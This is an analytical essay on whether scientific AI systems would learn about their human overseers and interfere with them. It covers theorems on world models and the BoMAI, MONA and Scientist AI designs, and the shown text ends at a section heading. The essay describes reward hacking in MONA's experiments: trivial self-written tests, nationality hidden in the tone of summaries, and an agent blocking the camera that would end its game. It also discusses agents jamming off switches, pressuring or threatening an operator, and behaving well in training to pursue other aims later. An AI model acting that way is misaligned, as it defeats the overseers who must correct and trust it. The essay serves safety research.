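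He imagines trying to keep an AI from learning that the Earth is round. This is easy at first, because the developers can feed it writings by people who believe the Earth is flat. But a system that gets better at science will eventually come across facts like those Eratosthenes used in ancient Egypt. At noon on midsummer's day, the Sun is directly overhead at Syene, while shadows in Alexandria, about 800 kilometres away, show it about 7.2 degrees from the vertical. That angle is a fiftieth of a circle, so the Earth must be about 40,000 kilometres around.

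The developers can't prevent this by training the AI not to use trigonometry, because that would ruin it as a scientist. They also can't count on catching the belief while it is still weak, because the AI first gradually learns about shadows, angles and maps, and may then reach the conclusion suddenly when it combines them.

A system in a laboratory can find similar clues about people. Suppose technicians stop 40% of an apparatus's runs because they need it for other work. They interrupt 56% of runs on weekdays and none at weekends, which averages 40% over a week with equal numbers of runs each day. A system that knows nothing about people can still compare this weekly pattern with a constant 40% risk. Each uninterrupted weekend run is 1/0.6 times as likely under the weekly pattern as under the constant risk, so ten of them favour the weekly pattern by about 165 to 1. The system has then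 learned that something follows a seven-day cycle. It could use this harmlessly by saving its longest tests for the weekend, but the cycle is also a first clue that the technicians exist.

Soares makes a parallel claim about advantages, though he says he offers little defence of it. Developers might let an AI learn the dangerous fact but train it not to use that knowledge. Soares answers with the example of Paul Tibbets, who dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Tibbets's mother had probably taught him not to hurt people, and few people could murder a hundred thousand people in person, but neither stopped him. The example illustrates Soares's earlier argument that a capable AI may reach deception by a route its training never covered.

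The argument about truths is strong when the hidden fact affects the data that the system studies. A system that studies experimental data has to explain why the apparatus keeps stopping on weekdays. A mathematical system doesn't, because prime numbers don't depend on whether a technician is in the room. It can still pick up clues about people from how they word its problems.

### What a capable agent has to know

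A mathematical result supports part of Soares's argument. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent can't become good at many goals without learning how its environment works.

The environment has a finite number of states. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, it moves to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $p$ that depends on $s$, $a$ and $s'$. The agent has at least two actions, sees the whole state, chooses without randomness and can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of steps, such as "reach state A, then reach state B", or a choice between such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's *depth*. The agent counts as competent up to depth $n$, with failure rate $\delta$, if its chance of achieving each goal up to that depth is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

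An observer who sees only which actions such an agent picks for different goals can then work out an estimate $\hat{p}$ of each probability. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is limited by

$$|\hat{p}-p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}$$

In the proof, the agent faces a series of choices. Suppose that heating a sample produces crystals 70% of the time. The agent can press one button to aim for crystals in at most $k$ of the next 100 attempts, or another to aim for more than $k$. A competent agent will choose "more" when $k$ is small and "at most" when it is large. If it switches near $k = 70$, its choices reveal the 70% chance even if it has never stated that figure.

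When the true probability is 70%, an agent that performs perfectly up to depth 101 gives an estimate within 0.065 of it. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate still gives an estimate within about 0.02 if it maintains that rate up to depth 10,001. So even a rather unreliable agent must encode detailed knowledge of its environment if it can pursue long enough goals.

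Richens and colleagues also tested the idea on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not strictly apply to them. The researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to pursue longer goals.

The result differs for myopic agents, whose goals concern only what happens immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of an optimal myopic agent need not reveal anything about the size of a given probability. Such an agent can choose optimally by knowing which action is more likely to work, without knowing how likely that is.

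None of this proves that a scientific AI must learn about people. The theorem covers only the states in the description of the environment, so if those states are temperatures and chemical mixtures, the agent doesn't have to know about the technician. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a world model need not capture every aspect of its environment. If the description does include the switch, a sufficiently capable agent has to encode how its actions affect the chance of being switched off. But it may miss rare events. For a one-in-a-thousand event, the permitted error at depth 101 is 0.0045, more than four times the event's probability. The theorem also doesn't cover a permanent shutdown, because the agent couldn't leave the "off" state.

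The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information, but it also doesn't show what the agent uses that information for. Richens and colleagues caution that the result doesn't prove the agent plans with it. An agent could encode the effect of a switch without having any reason to jam it.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their environment, provided their failure rate is below one half. The extension still assumes that the agent's goals concern the true state of the world. If they concern only what the agent observes, an optimal agent need not know the world behind its observations. The science-only design may therefore still be possible, because a system scored on instrument readings might do well without knowing who maintains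 the instruments. However, Cifuentes shows only that such ignorance is possible, and training may still produce an agent that works out what lies behind the readings.

### Judging a design without its consequences

Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett argued in 2024 that AI able to do large-scale science would probably be dangerous. Nobody can tell an AI exactly how to cure cancer, so developers have to specify the task by its outcome. The AI then has to overcome obstacles the developers could not predict and learn facts that were not in its training. Gillen and Barnett conclude that it will behave approximately like a consequentialist in Yudkowsky's sense, choosing actions to bring about a particular future.

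A commenter objected that doing science could be more like playing chess, in that an AI could look for designs with good scientific properties without considering what would happen once people used them. An AI that has to build a fusion rocket needs to change the world, but one that only designs a rocket from general principles may not. The commenter thought an AI would usually learn to solve such problems directly, because predicting how its answer would affect the real future would complicate the task unnecessarily.

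The reply was that science requires contact with the real world. Existing simulations are probably not good enough to design a working fusion rocket, so someone has to take measurements, run experiments and revise the design. The AI also can't recognise a good design without considering what would happen to a rocket built that way, including whether its metal would crack.

Both sides thought the AI could avoid this by judging its design by what would happen in an imagined world that resembles ours in the relevant respects. The commenter warned against making that world too detailed. If it includes the political obstacles to building a reactor, the best design may include ways to overcome them. A simulation that contains metal and plasma but no politicians gives the AI no reason to include these. Such a simulation will be less useful, though, if the real project fails for political reasons.

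This seems a good answer for designs that people can test in a simulation. It is less convincing for a cancer cure, because designers know how to define success only in terms of living, healthy patients. The defenders of the report added that any measure of "scientific value" would probably depend on human judges, so training on it would teach the AI about those judges. The commenter accepted that a fully automated scientist would be dangerous and that developers must be careful about what they reward. But he did not accept that knowing about the real world is enough to give an AI goals about it. His objection is well supported, because the four conditions require a score that rewards interference as well as a world model that includes the obstacle.

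Experiments may not be special in this respect, either. One researcher began a project on scientific AI after guessing, in November 2022, that forming hypotheses and designing experiments would tend to make a system agentic. She later gave up the guess because she couldn't explain why following a recipe wouldn't have the same effect, since cooking also requires a system to keep track of what it is doing and recover from mistakes. If she was right to give it up, the risk comes from long real-world tasks in general, not just scientific ones.

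### Can a specialist acquire new desires?

Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg offer a different reason to trust a specialised system. They argue that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play board games, could not become a general agent. On their account, an agent acts on beliefs about how to get what it desires, and new desires can develop only from those it already has. An AI with desires about a single domain therefore can't acquire desires about others. If they are right, a physics system could learn about people and still have no desires that involve them.

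Richard Ngo replied that this doesn't explain how the AI got its first desire. Desires can also come from changes to the system itself. For example, an AI trained to play the strategy game *StarCraft* starts with no desires and ends up wanting to win, because training changes its parameters. The same process could produce a general agent if the training environment were complex enough.

Ngo also objected to their definition of intelligence, which measures a system by how well it achieves its own goals. By that standard, a rock whose goal was to behave like a rock would be superintelligent. One reader added that a language model might learn to act like an agent to predict text that agents had written.

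Ngo has the better argument about how desires arise, but a weaker version of Jebari and Lundborg's claim holds for closed domains. The commenter who compared science to chess pointed out that if training rewards only good chess, any thought about the outside world uses resources that could improve the system's moves. Training should therefore remove such thoughts, unless the system becomes able to tamper with the training. This argument doesn't apply to an AI that runs a laboratory, because thinking about the technicians' schedule can improve its results.

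### Proteins, proofs and laboratories

Existing AI systems provide evidence about these arguments, but the evidence differs with the kind of system and problem.

| Kind of work | Does the system know about people? | What checks the answer? | What could interference gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold predicting protein shapes | Hardly at all | Measured protein shapes | Nothing the system can represent |
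| A language model searching for a proof | Yes | A proof-checking program | More computing power |
| An agent running a laboratory | Probably, or it could learn | Instruments and human judges | Equipment, materials and uninterrupted runs |

AlphaFold is the best evidence for the science-only proposal. It does valuable scientific work that people can't do, and it doesn't need a model of people to do it. Shah cited it in his conversation with Garrabrant as proof that such work is possible. But he was willing to bet that developers would not get good *general* scientific reasoning this way, because it is much easier to learn reasoning from people than to rediscover it.

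Recent AI mathematics supports his bet. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 papers covering hundreds of problems, as the Hindustan Times reported in *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. The release included a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI later corrected or withdrew some of the papers, according to Roberts in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*.

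Then, on 20 November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the full hypothesis with Claude. He released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several checking programs.

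Claude is a general language model trained on human writing, so if it worked safely, ignorance of people was not the reason. The researcher who gave up her guess about experiments had already concluded that a scientific assistant confined to its subject was unrealistic unless developers changed how they build AI, because language models are trained on text from the internet.

The proof matters to the conjecture because people had used the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate the danger. Understanding AI recalls that the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware. In November, Yudkowsky called the result "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". But there have been no reports that Claude tried to seize computers for the proof. Gillen and Barnett's report lists proving Fermat's Last Theorem as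 an example of large-scale science, and one reader of the report wrote that focusing on novel science now looked like a mistake. As far as anyone could tell, the AIs behind the Riemann proof had behaved well.

That is a fair criticism of any argument that difficulty alone leads to interference. Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so it was about as hard as a closed problem can be. In 2021, Yudkowsky thought a system might not need goals about the real world to solve this kind of problem. His comment about the canary seems to concern how powerful AI has become, not whether a system interferes with the world to finish a proof.

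The proof is still weak evidence about an agent working alone. Alpöge worked on it for about six weeks, according to UA.News' *Organizations verify Riemann hypothesis proof using Claude AI*, although he said Claude contributed much more than he did towards the end. One mathematician quoted in Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* thought this exchange showed AI working "more like a tool". Developers were also already supplying computing power, so a system had less to gain from seizing computers. The Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing power for its own attempt at the most famous problems. A proof checker confirms that an argument is valid, but it can't show what else the system tried while looking for it.

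Laboratory science is harder to separate from the rest of the world than these proofs were. A chemist can't check a new synthesis by running a program over its description. Someone has to order the materials, share the equipment and decide when to stop a dangerous experiment. Even if developers removed every mention of people from the system's training data, late deliveries and interrupted runs would still give it evidence of human activity. Researchers could test whether a system stays ignorant of people by training it without data about them, letting it run a real apparatus for several months, and regularly checking whether it had learned to predict when the technicians would step in.

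## An agent rewarded only inside a closed room

An agent has a reason to stop a technician from switching off its apparatus only if the interruption would reduce its reward. Designers could therefore let an agent learn freely about people, as long as nothing it does to the outside world can increase its reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) develops such a design, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), and presents it as an exception to instrumental convergence.

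BoMAI uses reinforcement learning. Cohen and colleagues argue that a very capable ordinary reinforcement learning agent would take control of its own reward supply and neutralise anyone who might interfere, because doing so would get it the most reward. BoMAI also maximises reward, so its safety has to come from limits on where and when it can earn reward.

### The operator and the door

BoMAI's computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator and has no connection to the outside world. The agent prints a short text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. This continues for a fixed number of turns, called an episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the door stays shut until the computer has ended the episode and given a reward of 0 for every remaining turn. The next episode begins when an operator returns and the door locks again.

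BoMAI is myopic, meaning it chooses actions only for the reward they bring in the current episode. It might be able to persuade the operator to leave the room and seize a data centre, but the computer would have recorded the episode's last reward by the time he got through the door, so seizing the data centre could not increase it. Even an agent that knew how to take over the world would therefore gain no reward by doing so.

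Cohen and colleagues include a human operator because some tasks, such as proposing a research agenda, need a person to judge the answer. They don't count the operator as a safety measure, and a program could give the rewards for simple tasks.

Instrumental convergence still applies inside the room. The door button works much like the catalyst planner's off switch. If an episode has ten turns and the agent expects a reward of 0.8 on each, it loses 4.8 in expected reward if the operator leaves after the fourth turn. It therefore has a reason to keep him in the room, perhaps by promising that the next message will contain the answer he came for.

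The agent might also threaten the operator, demanding high reward and saying it will cause damage outside the room if it doesn't get it. Cohen and colleagues don't think this is extremely dangerous, because the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by going home and doing nothing. Their reply is sound as long as the operator remembers this option under pressure.

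### Learning from a mentor

BoMAI has to learn how its rewards come about. It starts with an enormous collection of possible world models, gives each a probability, and updates these probabilities as replies and rewards come in. At the start of each episode, it picks the most probable model and follows the plan that would earn the most reward if that model were true.

It also has to explore, which could be dangerous if it simply tried things out. So a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses all the actions in exploratory episodes. The probability that the agent calls in the mentor is

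$$p = \min\{1,\ \eta \cdot \text{IG}\}$$

where $\eta$ is a constant and IG is the information that the agent expects to gain from the episode. This is the same kind of quantity that the catalyst planner maximised, but here it covers both how the world works and how the mentor behaves.

Under this rule, the agent calls its mentor less and less often. When $p$ is below 1, the expected information gain from exploring is $p/\eta$. The agent explores with probability $p$, so it gains at least $p^2/\eta$ of information per episode on average. It starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so the sum of $p^2$ over all episodes must be finite too. For example, $p$ could be $1/n$ in episode $n$. The agent would then call the mentor about seven times in the first thousand episodes and only about seven more times in the rest of the first million.

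Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the long run, BoMAI earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better, because people don't learn everything they could from their observations, but they call this speculation.

### What the theorem promises

"Unambitious" means the agent doesn't seek arbitrary power in the outside world. "Asymptotically" means it becomes unambitious after some number of episodes and stays that way. The theorem doesn't specify how many episodes this takes.

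The agent needs this time because the room makes outside influence useless, but the agent acts on its beliefs, so it must also believe this. It might consider one world model in which the reward is whatever the operator enters, and another in which the reward is whatever a certain memory cell in the computer ends up containing. If nobody has ever tampered with the cell, both models have predicted every reward perfectly. An agent that believed the second model might trick the operator into starting a process, after he left the room, that would alter the cell. Wei Dai's imagined network, which aimed to minimise the loss value stored in its computer, raised the same difficulty.

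Since the evidence can't separate the two models, Cohen and colleagues make the agent favour the safe one from the start. They do this by limiting memory. A world model may use unlimited memory for calculations between episodes, but only $\ell$ cells during an episode, and its starting probability is proportional to

$$\beta^{\ell}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

The safe model can treat the outside world as frozen while the door is shut and compute what happened there later. The dangerous model has to compute the outside effects of the agent's words before it can produce the reward, which should take extra memory. With $\beta = 0.5$ and 20 extra memory cells, the dangerous model starts out about a million times less likely than the safe one, other things being equal, and that ratio stays the same as long as both models predict equally well.

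Cohen and colleagues call a model *benign* if its rewards don't depend on outside events that the agent caused in the same episode. Their safety theorem is

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} \Pr(\text{from some episode on, the agent always plans with a benign model}) = 1$$

The theorem assumes that the true world is among the agent's models and that nobody has tampered with the computer. It also assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. The theorem depends most on this last assumption, which nobody has proved.

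Cohen and colleagues did a rough check on ten standard test tasks for learning agents. For each task, they found the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median. The widest layer of that network had 20 units or fewer for tasks with two or three variables. For the two tasks with 24 variables, it had 400 units in one case and 1,600 in the other, so something besides the size of the world must matter. Cohen and colleagues claim only to have shown that the assumption is testable.

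### Leaks, early mistakes and usefulness

In the proposed design, the operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum, and another concrete box with a metal cage around it to block radio waves. He enters his replies by interrupting laser beams, so he never touches the hardware. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. Cohen and colleagues say the operator would still be much safer than a coal miner. They also consider whether he could send signals by blocking neutrinos, but dismiss this because a person stops only about one every few years.

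Vibration is a bigger problem, because something solid has to hold up the glass box. One proposal is to cancel the vibrations and bury what remains in random noise, but it leaves the engineering unsolved. A small leak might not matter much, however, because a message that gets out earns the agent nothing unless someone outside can use the leak to change its reward before the episode ends.

Mistakes before convergence are more worrying. Cohen and colleagues can offer only informal reasons why the agent would be safe in its early episodes. They expect it to learn very soon that opening the door ends its rewards, since the mentor can demonstrate this, and long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. That is plausible for an agent that starts out ignorant, but one built from a language model would start with detailed knowledge of the world and learn about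 the door afterwards.

The memory penalty may also prolong the dangerous period. If a true model of the room needs a thousand cells, then with $\beta = 0.5$ it starts out about $10^{301}$ times less likely than a model that needs none, other things being equal. The proof's upper limit on exploration grows as the true model's starting probability shrinks. The agent might learn much faster than this limit implies, but the proof gives no useful estimate of when the danger would end. A harsher penalty makes eventual safety more certain but also raises the limit.

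Nobody could run BoMAI as specified, because it would have to simulate the entire world and a vast number of alternatives to it. Cohen and colleagues hope that its safety features will carry over to practical systems. But the closed door limits the usefulness of even an ideal version. A chemist in the glass box can judge whether a synthesis looks convincing but can't try it. The agent is therefore rewarded for answers that convince the chemist, and these are only as reliable as the chemist's judgment.

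Cohen and colleagues don't regard this kind of deception as dangerous, because people can find the mistake and come back better informed. A team could, for instance, use the next episode to ask for the best argument against the agent's proposal. This works for a faulty proof, but it is less reassuring for a chemical procedure that somebody carries out before finding the fault. Harm to people outside the room would neither raise nor lower the agent's reward.

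People could run experiments between episodes and give the agent the results in the next one. The agent would have no reason of its own to suggest an informative experiment, because the benefit would come in a later episode. The operator would have to reward it for suggesting experiments that are likely to help.

### Replacing future reward with approval

Google DeepMind researchers built a training method around this idea. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine "myopic optimization" with "non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action at step $i$ that maximises

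$$r_i + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j\Big]$$

which is the immediate reward plus all the expected later ones, with $\gamma$ reducing the weight of distant rewards. MONA replaces the sum with an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later:

$$r_i + r^{A}_i$$

The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the action's results. Like a stop-gradient, the method makes training ignore one route to a higher score.

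If the catalyst planner jams the switch at step one and runs its test at step two, the test yields 0.531 bits instead of 0.319. Ordinary training credits the jamming with the extra 0.212 bits. MONA gives it only the credit the overseer thinks it deserves, and an overseer who wants to keep the switch working will give it none. But if a single step both jams the switch and runs the test, the extra yield counts as immediate reward and MONA doesn't remove it.

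MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. *Reward hacking* means earning high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it. It is *multi-step* when at least two steps are necessary. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three small environments they had designed to encourage such hacks. In the two that used language models, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether earlier steps got credit for later rewards.

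### Easy tests, coded summaries and a blocked camera

In the first environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned reward for writing valid, correct tests, even if they covered very little, and for passing them. The researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it would have started out too good to improve.

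After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write tests that a wrong program could pass. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. The ordinary agent earned more reward, but the MONA agent did better on high-quality tests that neither had seen.

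In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. A second model penalised any hint of nationality. The researchers had rigged the data so that accepting Welsh applicants and rejecting English ones was always rewarded, while deciding by cash flow was rewarded in 70% of cases. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

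The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4 and rarely triggered a penalty. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. Given identical finances, it described a Welsh applicant favourably and stressed how little money an English one had left over. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect its score. The penalty seems to have mattered little, since the ordinary agent still hid nationality in its tone when the researchers accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality openly.

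The third environment is the closest to the conjecture. An agent on a small grid earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the agent should score only once. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. In effect, it disabled its off switch to keep earning reward. The MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

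The camera agent was more likely to block the camera when the researchers set it to plan more steps ahead. But if the overseer's estimates were very inaccurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task at all. In another test, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA made it stop. A method that only kept the agent from discovering the trick could not have done this.

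### What MONA leaves unsolved

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming environment, an agent could look up the answers that the tests expect and write a program that just prints them. An agent also still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action. Each step therefore has to be small enough that the overseer can judge it and that it can't do serious damage on its own. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this could severely constrain very capable systems.

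The method depends on the overseer not knowing the outcomes. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading each summary. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen model, and the hack came back. A prediction market could cause the same problem, because traders who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly forecast a high reward and might not say why.

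This makes MONA awkward for experimental science, where people judge ideas by their results. The overseer can use what it learned from past experiments to decide how to reward the next proposal. But if the reward also depends on how the proposed experiment turns out, the agent again has a reason to influence the result.

MONA's main drawback is that agents won't learn good strategies that their overseers don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its match against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first took it for a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. MONA agents can still outperform people. If the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do from each position, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is probably unnecessary for present systems and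 recommend better monitoring instead.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the camera result using data the original researchers had released, then tried replacing their nearly perfect overseer with simple models trained to predict good and bad behaviour.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original data | 91.5% | 7.7% |
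| MONA with ideal approval, original data | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, Heath's best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm what the released data contain, but Heath did not repeat the full training. The new runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath did most of them only once. The agent with learned approval failed at the task nearly nine times in ten, and Heath acknowledges that an agent that can barely push a box has little chance to cheat. It is unclear whether longer training would teach it to do the task or to cheat.

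### Bounded jobs

Eric Drexler, who expects AI to arrive as a collection of specialised services, argued in 2019 that many tasks discourage long-range aims even without special training. If a service has a fixed amount of time and computing power for a job, whatever it uses for distant goals does nothing for that job. A service that designs molecules and has ten hours of computing time will have nine left for the design if it uses one to prepare for next year. Developers who compare it with a rival that uses all ten hours on the design will tend to keep the rival.

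This is a good argument against a service with its own agenda for next year, but a weaker one against interference that helps before the deadline. If the designer can spend the first of its ten hours taking over a second computer of the same size, it gets eighteen hours of computing in the remaining nine and beats the rival. The fixed budget discourages this only if the service can't exceed it. BoMAI's room is an attempt to enforce the limit physically.

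### Short-sighted parts, far-sighted whole

Drexler's services and MONA's steps also have to combine into something useful, and a sequence of short-sighted actions can amount to a long-range plan. This is intentional in MONA, where the overseer supplies the foresight, but it can also happen unintentionally. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models trained to predict only the next word fragment still produce coherent paragraphs.

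*Open Problems in Myopia*, by Evan Hubinger and a co-author, describes a button that gives an agent 1 point now and takes 10 points from it in the next episode. A myopic agent should press it. An agent that refrains gives up reward now for more later, and the same reasoning could lead an agent to behave well in training so that it can pursue other aims afterwards.

A clever myopic agent might leave the button alone anyway. It knows that its earlier self reasoned the same way and so probably made the same choice it makes now. It should therefore expect a total of −9 if it presses, having already lost 10 points, and 0 if it doesn't. It refrains for the sake of its own score in this episode, and its later self also benefits.

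Uncertainty about the time can have a similar effect. If pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000, an agent that doesn't know which step it is at won't press it once it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000. An AI that can't tell whether it is in training or in use may be in much the same position.

Hubinger and his co-author suggest looking for a deliberately limited decision procedure that ignores such arguments, and note that BoMAI may already have part of one. BoMAI plans as though its most probable world model were certainly true, so it might not hedge between different ideas of where it is in time. The two also warn that training an agent myopically doesn't ensure that it will think myopically, and that even an agent that does can have a bad short-term goal, such as never pressing the button.

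These arguments depend on an agent reasoning about copies of itself, but choosing among trained agents can produce a similar result without that reasoning, as it did in the prisoner's dilemma tests by Krueger and colleagues. A developer might train ten agents with MONA, watch each one work on projects for a month, and keep the one that finished the most. That choice rewards whatever helped over the whole month, including any interference the overseers missed. The developer could instead keep the agent whose individual steps the overseers liked best, but that agent's projects might fail even if every step looked sensible.

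## Scientist AI, a design without goals

BoMAI and MONA both keep a reward and limit what an agent can do to increase it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who helped develop modern neural networks, would rather build an AI that gets no reward for anything that happens in the world. He and twelve colleagues, including BoMAI's lead designer, Michael Cohen, proposed one called Scientist AI in the February 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Scientist AI would explain what it observes and estimate probabilities, and people could use it for research or to check what other AIs propose to do.

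Scientist AI can be given full information about people, off switches and deception, unlike a science system that is given no information about people. Its safety depends on a training score that no change in the outside world can improve.

### Theories and probabilities

The design has two main parts. The *world model* proposes theories about what causes what, and the *inference machine* uses these theories to answer questions. The world model favours theories that are short and fit the data. If a theory $T$ takes $\ell(T)$ bits to write down and the data are $D$, its probability is proportional to

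$$2^{-\ell(T)}\,P(D \mid T)$$

Someone asks a question with some context $x$ and a possible answer $y$. The inference machine returns the probability of $y$, averaged over all the theories:

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\,P(y \mid x, T)$$

Suppose a chemist asks whether heating a mixture will release a toxic gas. One theory, with a probability of 60%, implies a 1% risk, and another, with a probability of 40%, implies a 30% risk. Weighting each risk by the probability of its theory gives an answer of about 13%. A system that used only the more probable theory would have answered 1%, and the chemist might have heated the mixture.

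Nobody can add up every possible theory, so the inference machine would be a neural network that approximates the sum. The world model could generate as many practice questions as the developers had the computing power to train on. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect more computing power to make the answers more accurate and safer, but they acknowledge that researchers have tried these methods only on specialised theories that a fairly small network can produce.

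The system also has to learn from human writing without imitating the writers. The designers therefore record each statement as a claim somebody made, which may or may not be true. If a supplier writes that a catalyst is stable, the system learns that the supplier wrote this. It then weighs possible explanations, such as that the catalyst is stable or that the supplier wants to sell it. Similarly, the system treats a threat in a novel as evidence about novelists, so reading it gives the system no reason to make threats.

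### Three parts of agency

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it, and affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but can't move, may be very intelligent but has no affordances.

Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but a program that learns to tell cats from dogs is not, as long as its training weights both kinds of error equally. If the designers count mistakes about cats twice, the program acquires a small preference.

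Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances to escape human control. Removing any one of the three would therefore prevent most risks of this kind, and in one passage they say it would eliminate agency altogether. Scientist AI keeps its intelligence, but its designers try to remove goal-directedness by training it only to explain a fixed set of data. They also restrict its affordances by limiting its output to probabilities, with just one correct answer to each properly posed question. They restrict both because agency comes in degrees and either safeguard might fail.

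This seems reasonable for a system that works alone, but it is less convincing for one part of a larger system, because taking the goals out of one component doesn't remove them from whatever uses it. A guidebook has no goals and can't go anywhere, but a tourist who doesn't know where the museum is can use it to get there.

### Designing experiments

Bengio and colleagues claim that a system can design good scientific experiments without being an agent, which directly challenges the conjecture. In their research cycle, the world model contains several competing theories, and the system proposes experiments to help decide between them. People run the experiments and add the results to the data.

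There are far too many possible experiments to list, so the designers would train another network, the experiment generator, to propose them. Its training starts with imaginary experiments:

1. The generator proposes an experiment $e$.
2. The world model draws a theory $T$, with likelier theories coming up more often.
3. The system imagines a result $o$ that the experiment might give if $T$ were true.
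4. It calculates how much better $T$ predicts that result than the average of all the theories does:

$$\log_2 \frac{P(o \mid e, T)}{P(o \mid e)}$$

Suppose the theories together give a result a 50% chance and the chosen theory, $T$, gives it 90%. The score is 0.85 bits if the result occurs and −2.32 bits if it doesn't. If $T$ is true, the average score is 0.531 bits, the same as for the catalyst planner's better test. Another network learns to estimate such averages, and the generator learns to propose an experiment more often the more informative it is expected to be.

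All of this happens inside a computer, so training never rewards the generator for the results of a real experiment. But it does reward the generator for proposing experiments that would be informative if someone ran them. The proposed training method, a generative flow network (GFlowNet), teaches a network to produce outputs in proportion to their reward. The generator is therefore more likely to propose experiments that finish than experiments that someone interrupts. This tendency looks like a goal by the designers' own definition.

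Choosing in proportion to the reward reduces the problem slightly. If the catalyst planner could either jam the switch for 0.531 bits or leave it alone for 0.319, the generator would propose jamming it about 62% of the time, while a maximiser would always do so. But designers who want better experiments may make the generator favour high scores more strongly. If they raised each score to the tenth power, it would propose jamming the switch 99.4% of the time.

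Bengio and colleagues foresee that the system might tamper with its sources of information. They suggest ruling out tampering when they define the experiment, and using a second copy of Scientist AI to screen out dangerous proposals. Ruling it out works only for tampering that someone has thought to describe. For example, a protocol that locks the laboratory during a run might protect the sample from draughts or keep out a supervisor who wants to stop the run, and the generator would score the protocol higher for both effects.

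How much agency the system has also depends on who does the rest of the work:

| Arrangement | Who picks the experiment? | Who runs it and decides what comes next? |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI scores a chemist's list | The chemist | The chemist |
| The generator proposes experiments | The chemist, from the generator's proposals | The chemist |
| A program runs the highest-scoring proposal and feeds back the result | The program | The program |

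The scores could be the same in every arrangement. They are a calculation when a chemist reads them, but when a program acts on them, checks the result and tries again, the program and the scoring system together form an agent, because they select actions for their expected effects.

Engineers already build loops like this. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes Albert, a system that discovers laws by doing experiments. Its Explorer uses laboratory tools to make the first observations. Its Theorist proposes hypotheses and experiments to test them, and its Director chooses which hypothesis to test next. A log and a knowledge base store what they have learned. Scientist AI's generator does much the same job as the Theorist, so adding tools, a memory and a component that does the Director's job would turn it into a similar loop.

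### How the agency could come back

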